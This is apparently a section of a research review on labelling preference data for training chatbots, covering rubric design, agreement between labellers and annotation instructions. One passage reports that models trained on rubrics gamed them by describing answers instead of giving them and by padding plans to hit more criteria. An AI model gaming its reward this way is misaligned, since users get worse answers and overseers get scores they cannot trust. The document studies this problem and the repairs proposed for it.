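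*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) directly compares the judgements of two separate groups of physicians, one of 90 and one of 45. Its benchmark has 2,500 medical cases in Chinese, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria. Both groups graded responses from 11 models to 250 of the cases, so each group made 82,500 decisions, such as whether a response specified when to seek emergency care.

They measured agreement with macro-F1, which averages the overlap between the groups' marks on "met" and on "not met". A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and guessing would give about 0.5 here. Scores averaged 0.77 and ranged from 0.71 to 0.84 depending on which model had written the responses. Since both groups marked about half of the criteria as met, the average corresponds to raw agreement of roughly 77% and a kappa of about 0.54. That raw agreement is only slightly above the 73% for InstructGPT's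 labellers, so a yes-or-no format doesn't guarantee much higher agreement than an overall question, at least on difficult medical material.

Many disagreements were about responses that were broadly sensible but left something implicit. If a response advises a patient to "watch for worsening symptoms", one physician may count that as a warning about emergencies and another may want specific symptoms. AI judges also have to decide how explicit a response must be. GPT-5.1 marked only 37% of criteria as met, compared with 51% and 54% for the two groups of physicians. A smaller model that Zheng and colleagues trained on physicians' decisions agreed with both groups better than GPT-5.1 did.

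### What a list leaves out

Glaese and colleagues wrote their rules after consulting research on harmful language and, for the rules on advice, a legal expert. But when labellers probed for harm in general, at least 19 of 566 conversations contained kinds of harm that no specific rule covered, involving misinformation and dangerous information. The researchers therefore kept the general question about harm to help them find new rules, even though labellers agreed less about it.

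Some problems can't be put on such a list because they only appear across many responses. A chatbot might never say that women make bad scientists but still rarely mention women when asked about notable scientists. Sparrow's training reduced rule-breaking but increased bias on two tests of stereotyped answers. On one, about whom a pronoun refers to, the bias score rose from 0.06 to 0.10, on a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1 (every answer reinforces a stereotype).

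Wu and colleagues tested the effect of omitting a criterion by removing one of their three reward models at a time. Without the relevance reward model, responses became 76% longer as the model copied large parts of the source passages. Without the reward model for factual errors, the model answered directly but invented facts. Asked what it cost to raise the *Costa Concordia*, a cruise ship that sank in 2012, this version answered about $2 billion. In the source passage, that was the estimated cost of the whole disaster, including compensation and scrapping. Training can therefore worsen a quality that the criteria leave out if it conflicts with one they include.

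A checklist based on a user's request can easily omit safety, because people who ask for something dangerous don't usually ask for a safe answer. On the safety part of RewardBench, the checklist scores picked the right response 71% of the time, compared with 93% for Skywork. The checklist researchers say their method isn't a substitute for safety training.

A list can also include too much. When Zheng and colleagues had physicians write their own responses to 285 cases, other physicians found that those responses met only 34% of the criteria. The AI models' responses to a different sample of cases met about half. The AI responses may have been better, since most of the physicians were still in training. But busy physicians may also leave out things a patient doesn't need to hear, and a response that mentions everything scores higher on a list of 30 criteria.

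The criteria in *ClinConsensus* all count equally, so a reminder to see a doctor can earn as much credit as a warning about a dangerous drug interaction. Models met 60% of the generic criteria, such as clear communication and disclaimers, but 39% of those specific to the case. Zheng and colleagues therefore give no credit to a response that meets fewer than ten criteria. Only about 1% of the responses that met at least ten did so on generic criteria alone.

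### Items that overlap

If a list of five equally weighted criteria includes both "is concise" and "avoids unnecessary words", conciseness makes up two-fifths of the score, even though nobody intended that. Lists written by AI often have this problem. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), which combines lists from several AI "roles", reports that models sometimes write exactly the same criterion twice.

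Developers disagree about how much overlap between criteria to remove. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) discards a new criterion if an existing one covers at least 70% of its meaning. *Many Voices, One Reward* removes only exact duplicates, on the grounds that a criterion several roles suggest independently may be more important. This argument is reasonable when the roles represent different interests, but weaker when one model plays all of them, since the repetition may only reflect that model's tendencies.

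Related criteria don't always overlap. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) proposes checking for overlap by removing a criterion and seeing whether the list still tests the same things. By this standard, "the code compiles" and "the code passes its tests" are separate criteria, even though code can't pass its tests unless it compiles.

Overlap may do little harm in practice. In *CDRRM* (2026), deleting one or two criteria from the lists lowered accuracy only slightly, from 95.7% to 95.2% in one case and 95.4% in the other. But accuracy was so high to begin with that most of the test cases may have been easy to judge with almost any list.

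### Meeting the criteria without being good

In early versions of the checklist project, some models learned to describe the required response instead of writing it. Such a description can touch on every checklist item. The researchers fixed this by adding a criterion to every checklist that required the response to address the request directly, without unnecessary material and in a suitable tone. This criterion is almost as broad as an overall question.

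Length causes similar trouble. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans, using criteria that another model extracted from published papers. The plans quickly grew much longer, partly because a longer plan has more chances to satisfy each criterion. Goel and colleagues then strictly limited the length of the final plan but let the model reason for as long as it needed beforehand.

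Such problems have two sources. The judge may give credit for a criterion that the response doesn't meet, or the response may meet every criterion and still be bad. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates them by using stronger AI judges, which make fewer mistakes about individual criteria. These judges favoured the trained model over the model it started from when they applied the list, but judges of the same class favoured the starting model when they compared the two without it. Better checking reduced this reversal but didn't remove it. The list had omitted the qualities at risk, such as factual precision, relevance and conciseness.

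Researchers have proposed several repairs. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random part of the list of criteria at each training step, so that the model can't tailor its responses to a fixed set. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to fix weak lists before training starts, and *MetaRubric* (2026) revises them during training in response to the model's errors. To detect gaming, *Rubric Dropout* compares the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge. But both judges use the same criteria, so the comparison can't reveal a quality missing from the list.

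An overall question can show whether training on a list of criteria produces responses that people prefer, especially when experts answer. In a study that took 225 hours, Goel and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to compare plans that a model wrote before and after such training. The experts preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of the research goals and approved 84% of the extracted criteria. Training on a list can therefore produce responses that people prefer overall, at least when length is limited and experts accept most of the criteria. However, nobody carried out the research to see which plans worked.

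## How the question affects agreement between labellers

Sparrow's labellers agreed more about specific harm rules than about harm in general. It is harder to tell whether narrow questions also increase agreement when labellers compare two responses, because most projects ask only one kind of question about each pair. A team at Peking University asked both kinds. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the team's labelling procedure, and Dai and colleagues compared that procedure with a single overall question.

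### Two narrow rankings against one overall ranking

The procedure had two stages. In the first, a labeller read a prompt and one response together and checked them against 14 categories of harm, including violence, theft and animal abuse. The labeller could mark the pair "safe" even if the request was dangerous, provided the response removed the danger, for instance by refusing and explaining the law. In the second stage, labellers saw several responses to the same prompt, with their safety labels, and ranked them once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

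The instructions made the two rankings as separate as possible. When ranking for helpfulness, labellers had to ignore safety, morality and even correctness, so a more detailed plan for a crime counted as more helpful. When ranking for harmlessness, they had to place every safe response above every unsafe one, and to prefer a response with advice or legal facts to a bare refusal. The researchers learned early on that labellers might struggle with this artificial separation, so they wrote guides to explain it. They also tested about 200 candidates, marking them against the researchers' own answers, and kept the 70 who scored at least 90%.

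For the comparison, Dai and colleagues had labellers judge the responses from the first round of their project again. These responses came from Alpaca-7B, a small open model. This time, labellers gave a single preference that covered both helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Question | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Which response is more helpful? | 69.00% | 0.38 |
| Which response is more harmless? | 66.53% | 0.33 |
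| Which response is better overall? | 61.65% | 0.23 |

The kappa values are estimates that assume labellers choose between two responses and pick each equally often, so that guessing produces 50% agreement. Raw agreement is about an eighth higher for helpfulness than for the overall question, but agreement beyond chance is about 60% higher.

Labellers probably disagree more on the overall question because they weigh helpfulness and harmlessness differently. If so, the extra disagreement should come mainly from pairs in which the two attributes conflict, but the averages don't show whether it does. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a later dataset from the same team that has both kinds of label for the same pairs, so researchers could use it to check which attribute the overall choice tends to follow.

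A developer who wants both narrow answers needs labellers to agree on both questions. If agreement on one question were independent of agreement on the other, two labellers would give the same two answers 0.69 × 0.665 = 46% of the time. Without that assumption, the figure could be from 36% to 67%. Random guessing would produce 25% agreement, so kappa for the two answers together would be about 0.28, slightly above the 0.23 for the overall question. Each narrow answer is more reliable than an overall one, and the developer learns more from having both, but labellers would still differ on at least one answer for about half of the response pairs.

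### Weak points in the comparison

The result comes from one team and one model, and most of the prompts were about safety, where helpfulness and harmlessness conflict more than usual. It also has no error bars. The gap for helpfulness would be statistically significant with about 320 pairs per question, and the smaller gap for harmlessness with about 740, but the sample may have been smaller. In the first release of BeaverTails, which appears to contain the same first-round data, only one labeller handled each response, so the agreement figures must come from additional labelling.

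The team's larger dataset gives more reason for caution. In the full version of BeaverTails, several labellers judged each response, and they agreed on 62.39% of helpfulness comparisons and 60.91% of harmlessness comparisons. Both questions are narrow, yet agreement was about the same as the 61.65% for the overall question. Agreement on helpfulness differed by 6.6 percentage points between the two datasets, nearly as much as the 7.4-point gap between helpfulness and overall preference in the direct comparison. Dai and colleagues used the same responses for both questions in that comparison, so differences in the responses can't explain the gap, but a change in labellers or in their training could still explain some of it.

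Dai and colleagues also report that researchers approved at least 90% of the labels they inspected for the narrow questions and fewer than 80% for the overall question. But the team accepted a batch only if researchers approved at least 90% of the labels they sampled from it, so every accepted batch meets that threshold by definition.

The approval figure also seems inconsistent with the agreement between labellers. If two labellers each match the researchers on 90% of pairs, they should agree with each other on at least 80%, but they agreed on 69% or less. The researchers may have approved any label they could defend, even if they would not have chosen it themselves, or the team may have measured agreement before it sent rejected batches back. Still, the drop in approval shows that the overall labels would have failed the team's own inspection.

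The safety labels may also have affected the harmlessness figure. When one response in a pair is safe and the other unsafe, the rules dictate their order, so two labellers who see the same safety labels will almost always agree. If a third of the pairs were of this kind, the overall figure of 66.53% would imply only 50% agreement on pairs where both responses were safe or both were unsafe, which is the rate expected from guessing.

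Labellers agreed much more on BeaverTails' safety labels than on its harmlessness rankings. In the full dataset, they gave the same safe-or-unsafe label 81.68% of the time, a kappa of about 0.63, compared with a kappa of about 0.22 for the rankings. Both questions are about harm, but the ranking also requires labellers to order pairs such as two polite refusals or two burglary plans. So the form of a question can affect agreement more than whether it is narrow or overall.

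Breaking up the yes-or-no question also helped. For the project's first two weeks, labellers judged safety and ranked the responses in one step. They often disagreed with the researchers about what counts as a harmless answer to a harmful prompt, and about subjects such as gun control. After the team introduced the 14 categories and a separate first stage, agreement in quality checks rose by about 15%. The team made both changes at once, and labellers were also gaining experience, so the categories may not explain the whole increase.

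Agreement was much higher in the *PKU-SafeRLHF* dataset, at 82% to 88% among labellers, inspectors, researchers and GPT-4. But the labellers saw GPT-4's recommended label and analysis before deciding, and they could set aside prompts that were highly subjective or beyond their knowledge. Both practices would raise agreement whichever question the labellers answered.

### Why figures from different projects can't be compared

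Other projects' figures seem to offer a quick way to check whether narrow questions produce more agreement.

| Project | What people judged | Who is compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful and harmful data | More helpful or more harmful response | Labellers and researchers | 63% (raw) |
| InstructGPT | Better response overall | Labellers | 73% (raw) |
| Sparrow | Whether a conversation broke a specific harm rule | Labellers | 0.53 (alpha) |
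| Hosking and colleagues | Whether a text contains a factual error | Labellers | 0.64 (AC1) |
| Hosking and colleagues | Whether a text refuses a reasonable request | Labellers | 0.94 (AC1) |

Agreement was ten points higher with InstructGPT's overall question than with Anthropic's separate questions, but other differences between the studies may explain the gap. Anthropic compared its labellers with researchers, had not screened them for agreement, and asked questions that also covered honesty and manners. InstructGPT's labellers ranked up to nine responses at once, which may have produced many easy pairs of a very good response and a very bad one.

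Hosking and colleagues measured agreement on yet another scale, AC1. They collected five judgments for each of 200 randomly chosen pairs of texts and calculated AC1 for each kind of error. It was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors. They attribute the difference to effort, since anyone can see a refusal but checking a fact takes work. That is plausible, but AC1 also tends to be higher for rare errors. Two labellers who each marked 3% of texts as refusals at random would score 0.94. If they each marked 16% of texts as factually wrong at random, they would score 0.63. Cohen's kappa would be 0 in both cases.

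There is better evidence that facts are hard to judge, since Hosking and colleagues' labellers missed most of the factual errors the researchers found. High agreement can hide this problem. Suppose a fifth of responses contain an error, and each labeller independently misses 80% of the errors but never reports one that isn't there. Two such labellers would agree on 94% of responses and have an AC1 of 0.93, but their kappa would be only 0.17. A question about factual errors is about as narrow as a rating question can be, but its narrowness doesn't help labellers who can't easily find the answer.

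Showing responses side by side may help labellers agree even when they don't have to choose between them. Hosking and colleagues based their procedure on RankME, a 2018 study of text-generation systems, which found that people agreed most when they saw several outputs for the same input and scored each one.

### Why labellers choose different responses

Datasets usually contain one combined label per pair, which hides who disagreed. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual labels for two datasets. In MultiPref, four labellers compared each pair and could declare a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five labellers scored each response separately for helpfulness, and the researchers used the difference between the two scores as the preference. They counted a pair as diverging if labellers favoured different responses, unless every preference was slight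 or a tie.

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with diverging preferences | 39% | 24% |
| Pairs where labellers strongly preferred opposite responses | 11% | 15% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.27 | 0.39 |

HelpSteer2's question about helpfulness is the narrower of the two, and its labellers disagreed less often. But the rate of disagreement also depends on the number of labellers. If each labeller has a 10% chance of going against the common view, three labellers will disagree on 27% of pairs and four will disagree on 34%. HelpSteer2's labellers also gave scores instead of directly choosing a winner, so many of their mild preferences appear as ties.

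To find out what caused the disagreements, three of the researchers read 50 diverging pairs from each dataset and noted every likely reason.

| Likely reason | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| The request has more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in poetry | 14% | 22% |
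| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Level of technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |

For example, labellers disagreed about two responses to a user who asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One discussed the factors to consider in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. They also disagreed when a user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described what such a server is like, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Other disagreements were about refusals, including which of two refusals was better.

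Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects personal preferences rather than labelling mistakes. A narrow question could remove some of this disagreement, since labellers who judge only factual accuracy have no reason to disagree over headings. HelpSteer2 shows that a question about helpfulness leaves most of the reasons for disagreement in place, because people differ over whether length and formatting help. A narrow question also can't remove disagreement caused by an ambiguous request, because labellers who interpret the request differently will disagree about which response is more helpful or more correct.

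The researchers inferred these reasons from the texts without asking the labellers. A labeller who picked the shorter necklace response may consistently prefer short answers, or may have been in a hurry that day. Whether a developer should keep such disagreements in the data depends partly on the reason for them.

### Ties and close calls

Labellers sometimes disagree about whether the responses really differ. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026) asked six people to compare 120 pairs of language model answers, with ties allowed. They dropped one person who agreed with the other five less than those five agreed with each other. The remaining five had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.47.

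In 63% of disagreements, one labeller declared a tie and the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68. This kappa excludes pairs that either labeller called a tie, so it applies only to the easier pairs. Dropping the sixth labeller also raised both figures somewhat. But the results suggest that people often agree about the direction of a difference and disagree about whether it is big enough to matter.

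An interface without ties would produce a different agreement figure from the same opinions. Suppose that labellers who would have declared a tie must instead pick a winner at random. About half of the disagreements between a tie and a winner would become agreements, while about half of the cases where both labellers would have declared a tie would become disagreements. The net effect depends on which of these cases is more common.

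Narrow questions are especially likely to produce ties. The instructions for BeaverTails' harmlessness ranking told labellers to expect completely equal answers very rarely, and to use their best judgment when two were hard to separate. Discouraging ties on such a narrow question may be why labellers agreed so little on the ranking.

### Asking the same person again

Repeating a question later is one way to tell lasting preferences from passing ones. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of this kind in a study of chatbots that remember personal details. Participants compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal information about them and one without, and chose which they would rather receive. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

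| First answer | Same response preferred after three days |
|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

A change to "about the same" counted as not repeating the choice, so fewer than 32% of the choices may have reversed completely. The sample is also small. Even if all 75 comparisons were independent, the true repetition rate could plausibly be from 57% to 77%, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance.

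The result still shows how inconsistency within each person could lower agreement between people. Suppose that everyone has a settled preference about each pair but gives the opposite answer 20% of the time. A person would then repeat an earlier choice 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, as in this study. Two people with identical preferences would also agree only 68% of the time. If Dai and colleagues' labellers were equally inconsistent, their 61.65% agreement on the overall question would mean that they shared a settled preference for about 82% of the pairs.

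The two groups and their tasks were very different, so this comparison is only an illustration, but it shows why low agreement does not prove that labellers have different values. Narrow questions might improve agreement by making each person's answers more consistent, by removing differences in how people weigh the attributes, or both. A useful next experiment would investigate this by asking the same people both narrow and overall questions more than once.

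Ghafouri and colleagues found similar inconsistencies in PRISM, an existing dataset. In 683 cases, the same participant had rated two nearly identical exchanges on the 100-point scale, and in 20% of these the ratings were at least 15 points apart. One participant gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

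People can rate equivalent prompts differently even when the question is narrow. In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people rated only how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100. For three pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by changing boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues treat these as the same dangerous request in different words. But a person who knows little about reactors might take the second for an engineering problem, so some of these differences may reflect a misunderstanding of the prompt.

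### Agreement and validity

Labellers can agree on an answer that isn't valid, meaning that it doesn't measure what the developer wants to know. For example, labellers who all trust an assertive tone can agree that a false response is accurate. Valid answers can also differ, since labellers who disagree about a poem may all be reporting their tastes correctly.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check validity before deciding how to combine labels. They describe four things that a label may record:

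- **A non-attitude.** The labeller has no opinion but has to answer, as with the greeting.
- **A constructed preference.** The labeller forms an opinion on the spot, based on whatever stands out. The answer about Kanye West may seem balanced one day and evasive the next.
- **A measurement artefact.** Something about the task distorts the answer, for example when a labeller misreads the response.
- **A genuine preference.** The labeller has a real opinion, although it may not be fully settled.

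These categories come from decades of research on surveys and decision-making. In one classic study, people who answered the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Other experiments found that people may choose one option but rate the other higher.

To tell the categories apart, Ghafouri and colleagues propose checking whether a labeller gives consistent answers when nothing relevant has changed.

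| Check | What the developer does | What inconsistent answers suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Repeats an item in a later session | The labeller has no settled opinion |
| Wording | Presents the same content in different words | The answer depends on surface details |
| Order | Swaps the order of the responses | The labeller is taking shortcuts |
| Related items | Asks about several items that involve the same value | The labeller isn't applying a consistent view |

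These checks can't detect a consistent misreading of the question. Researchers need other methods to find out how people interpret it, such as interviews or comparing how different groups respond to the same items.

The researchers applied the four categories to 44 cases from PRISM in which a participant gave clearly different ratings to identical exchanges. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These proportions don't apply to labels in general, because the sample contains only inconsistent ratings. The researchers also relied on content to classify the cases, treating every inconsistent rating of generic content as a non-attitude. But a participant might have rated the same greeting differently for a reason, such as having compared it with better or worse greetings from other models.

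Inconsistent labellers can change the combined label. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the participants rated prompts as more harmful than the other half did, by an average of 13 points out of 100. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent people, the majority verdict (harmful or not) changed for 18.6% of prompts. Demographic, political and psychological characteristics explained almost none of the inconsistency, so screening by them would not have identified these people in advance.

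The 18.6% shows that the choice of labellers matters, but the new verdicts aren't necessarily better. Someone who gives every alarming prompt a score near 100 will look very consistent, because their scores have little room to vary. Removing inconsistent people may therefore favour strict raters over careful ones. Some close verdicts would also flip if the researchers removed people at random. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering labels this way would produce a better reward model. They suggest that developers start by repeating a few items to see how consistent their labellers are.

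## Writing the instructions

Labellers who read "helpful" in different ways will disagree even if they have the same values. Clearer instructions can reduce this disagreement, but the developer first has to decide whose standard the labels should record. For example, a developer who asks whether a joke is offensive may want to know whether it breaks company policy, whether most users would mind it, or whether the public wants chatbots to tell such jokes. The same labeller could answer each of these questions differently.

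### What the labels are for

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles labellers can play. In the extension role, they apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide themselves, and the designers can overrule any answer they disagree with. In the evidence role, labellers know something the designers don't, either about a fact or about what a community believes. In the authority role, they represent the public in deciding how the system should behave. Coyne compares them to a small legislature, whose decisions count because of who made them.

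| Role | Possible wording | Who should label | What disagreement means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | "Which best fits company policy?" | People likely to answer as the designers would | Somebody has misjudged what the designers want |
| Evidence about a fact | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | People with the relevant knowledge | Somebody is wrong |
| Evidence about a community's views | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | The community may be divided |
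| Authority | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | A random, representative sample | People want different things, and a fair procedure has to settle it |

Raters who are asked about a community's views have to predict what most people think, and they can be wrong, so some of their disagreement would be error. A developer who wants to measure how divided the community is should ask a representative sample whether they personally find an item offensive and record the share who say yes.

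The authority wording can also change people's answers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which people changed their labels when they believed the labels would train a system. Some overrode their own judgment to teach the system a norm they wanted it to have.

Coyne argues that some combinations of roles are self-defeating. If labellers are supposed to represent the public, the developer can't remove those who disagree with the designers, or use worked examples to steer them towards the designers' views. Both practices suit the extension role, and InstructGPT's developers used them openly. They wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they looked for labellers who matched the researchers' answers at least 75% of the time.

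Coyne places Anthropic's project in the evidence role because Anthropic left labellers to interpret "helpful" and "harmless". Coyne also places Sparrow there, which is more debatable. Whether a response contains financial advice is a factual question, but DeepMind decided that financial advice was against the rules, so the labellers were also extending the designers' judgment.

When the instructions don't specify a role, each labeller has to choose one. InstructGPT's labellers had to ensure that responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that they could have applied company policy, their own values or the community's standards, and suggests that such confusion partly explains low agreement in RLHF projects. In OpenAI's survey of its labellers, all 19 who replied said the instructions made their task clear, but labellers can find an instruction clear and still interpret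 it differently from one another. Coyne calls for experiments on how instructions affect labellers.

Coyne mainly recommends choosing the labellers' role separately for each attribute. The designers can decide whether a chatbot sounds excited or neutral, while people with the right knowledge should judge whether a medication dose is correct. A community's views should determine whether song lyrics are offensive. Representatives of the public should decide whether a chatbot takes a position on who won the 2020 US election or declines to answer. A labeller who answers an overall question has to act as employee, expert and citizen at once. This is a good argument for narrow questions, though somebody still has to decide how much each answer counts.

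### Imposing a standard or inviting opinions

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2022) draws a simpler distinction between prescriptive instructions, which impose one standard, and descriptive instructions, which invite each labeller's own view. To compare them, the researchers randomly assigned 60 people in the UK to three groups of 20, and each group judged the same 200 Twitter posts.

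The descriptive group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and was told to disregard what other people might think. The prescriptive group answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and was given a link to detailed guidelines and asked to disregard their own feelings. A control group answered the same question as the prescriptive group but had only a short definition, which required a post to be abusive and to target a protected group or its members.

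| Instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.90% | 0.20 |
| Criteria with detailed guidelines | 93.72% | 0.78 |
| Criteria with a short definition | 72.50% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among more than two labellers, corrected for chance. It is low in two of the groups, despite raw agreement above 70%, because one answer was much more common than the other. Based on these figures, labellers who guessed, giving each answer at the same rates, would have agreed about 67% of the time.

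The control group's result suggests that a one-sentence definition does not reliably fix a vague question. Its members agreed with each other no more than people giving personal opinions did, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. The control group's prompt also lacked the request to disregard personal feelings, so the guidelines may not explain the entire rise in kappa from 0.15 to 0.78, but that one sentence probably explains little of it.

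The gain may be smaller in ordinary labelling. Röttger and colleagues used only posts on which earlier labellers had split two to one, so there was a lot of disagreement for the guidelines to remove. Their labellers also answered a yes-or-no question about posts of at most 140 characters, which is easier than comparing two long responses.

The choice of approach determines how the developer should handle disagreement between labellers. With prescriptive instructions, disagreement is a reason to retrain a labeller or fix the guidelines. The guidelines also make the standard visible, so outsiders can challenge it, but they can become very long. A whistleblower revealed that Facebook's moderators had 300 pages of them. With descriptive instructions, the developer should keep every label, because a majority vote would erase the differences that the labels are supposed to record. Capturing a representative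 range of opinions may take dozens or even hundreds of labellers per item.

Röttger and colleagues warn against leaving open whether annotators should give their own opinions or apply a shared standard, because the resulting data is neither a survey of opinion nor a consistent application of one standard. Preference data collected without defining the rating terms, such as Anthropic's, has this problem.

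Developers who write guidelines usually have no record of which one a labeller applied. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes storing the relevant guidelines with each label. If two labellers disagree, the developer could then see whether they relied on different guidelines or applied the same one differently.

### Defining the attribute

InstructGPT's instructions for final evaluation give both definitions and examples. A helpful response follows the user's intention and helps with the task, for example by answering the question the user meant to ask and not rambling. A truthful response contains accurate information and doesn't mislead. For example, if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the response should correct the false premise instead of saying that the reason isn't totally clear. Without this example, a labeller might accept the vague reply because it contains no false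 statement.

OpenAI also dropped a question from early in the project, whether a response was "potentially harmful", because labellers had to speculate too much about how people would use the response. Toxic text, for example, is harmful from a chatbot but may be useful to someone training a toxicity detector. OpenAI replaced the question with more specific ones, such as whether a response denigrates a protected class or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant.

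Labellers also need to know what the system can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment in which people compared video clips of a simulated self-driving car. Participants whose instructions changed their beliefs about the car's abilities gave different preferences. For a chatbot, the instructions should at least state whether it can search the web, since that determines whether a quoted air fare could be genuine.

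### Saying what to ignore

A definition may not stop labellers from rewarding other qualities, so some instructions also list what to ignore. In *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026) asked six people which of two AI-generated images better matched a prompt. One prompt called for an animal beside a pond and a single small branch in the background. The correct image shows a cockroach and the branch as described, while the other shows a cat, a more typical animal, but gets the branch wrong.

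In one study, labellers had to check each image for the objects, counts, colours and positions specified in the prompt. They were also told not to prefer an image for being common, realistic, attractive or typical unless the prompt required it. Across 900 pairs, the majority chose the correct image 82% to 91% of the time, depending on the subject, and the average kappa between labellers was 0.68. But nobody judged the images without the second instruction, so the study doesn't show how much it helped.

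Instructions to ignore a factor don't always work. Hosking and colleagues told their labellers to judge factual accuracy regardless of relevance, but the labellers still marked more factual errors in responses that didn't belong to the prompt. AI judges can have similar trouble. Roy and colleagues told GPT-5 to consider only how well each image matched the prompt, but it scored the correct image higher in only 51% to 56% of pairs, counting ties as failures.

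### When attributes conflict

Labellers who understand every attribute still need to know which one takes priority when they conflict. OpenAI put helpfulness first for InstructGPT's training labels because teaching the model to refuse harmful requests would have required decisions that the researchers left for later work. Risks differ between applications, and the model might also have learned to refuse harmless requests. For the final evaluation, the researchers put truthfulness and harmlessness first because they really cared about those.

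The evaluation rule has an exception. A more helpful response can beat a more truthful or harmless one if it meets three conditions:

- It is much more helpful.
- It is only slightly less truthful or harmless.
- The task is not in a high-stakes area such as medicine, law, therapy or loan applications.

If two responses are about equally helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways, labellers should give the lower rank to the one more likely to harm the user, or declare a tie if they can't tell which that is. In borderline cases, they should ask which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

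This is more useful than an instruction to balance the attributes, but labellers still have to decide what "much" and "slightly" mean. The exception can also produce a cycle, in the same way as the rule Tversky studied. Suppose a user wants a plan for a day in Lisbon. Response A makes two accurate suggestions. B is much more helpful but gives one wrong opening time. C is much more helpful than B but has three mistakes. If one or two extra mistakes count as slight and three don't, B beats A and C beats B, but A beats C. InstructGPT's labellers ranked all the responses in one list, so they would have had to break the cycle themselves, and the rule doesn't specify how.

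OpenAI's instructions for a separate test of toxicity gave a simpler rule for conflicts. Labellers ranked continuations of a sentence by how respectful and plausible they were. If every continuation was plausible, differences in toxicity took priority, so a slightly less toxic continuation ranked higher even if it was slightly less plausible.

### Ties, facts and examples

Instructions should distinguish a tie from not knowing. Two responses with no factual errors are tied on accuracy, and a developer can train on that answer. If the labeller couldn't check the facts, there is no answer to train on. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues let participants choose "can't tell" and left those answers out of their data.

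The instructions can require labellers to check facts. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that began with human verification and then used AI to label far more data. Labellers had to use a search engine whenever a task involved factual claims. For code, they told a language model to run it and verify the result. They could consult AI assistants but had to make the decision themselves.

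A language model also wrote a guideline for each pair. It listed the qualities a user would want, explained how to choose between the two responses, and classified the pair by type of task, objectivity and controversy. Labellers checked and edited this material. The researchers also tested their process with parts removed, and report that the results confirmed the importance of the labelling protocol as a whole.

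A guideline for each pair can address details that general instructions miss, but it also exposes every labeller to the same suggestion. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) warn in *Annotation Sensitivity* that people who review a model's suggested labels may rely on them too much. A guideline that favours the wrong response could therefore raise agreement among labellers while lowering accuracy. One precaution is to have the model list what to check without indicating which response is better.

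Worked examples are most useful near a boundary. Kern and colleagues' instructions for labelling tweets include an example tweet that calls for a boycott of the Redskins, an American football team, because of its name. The tweet contains a hateful term but opposes racism, so it counts as offensive language, not hate speech. A labeller who had seen only obvious insults might have judged it by the word alone. For RLHF data, Ziegler and colleagues gave their labellers about 100 example comparisons.

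Practice with feedback may work even better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught two groups of ten people different rules for comparing the paths of a simulated vehicle. The training included a detailed example and practice questions with feedback. Both groups followed their rule significantly more closely than untrained people did.

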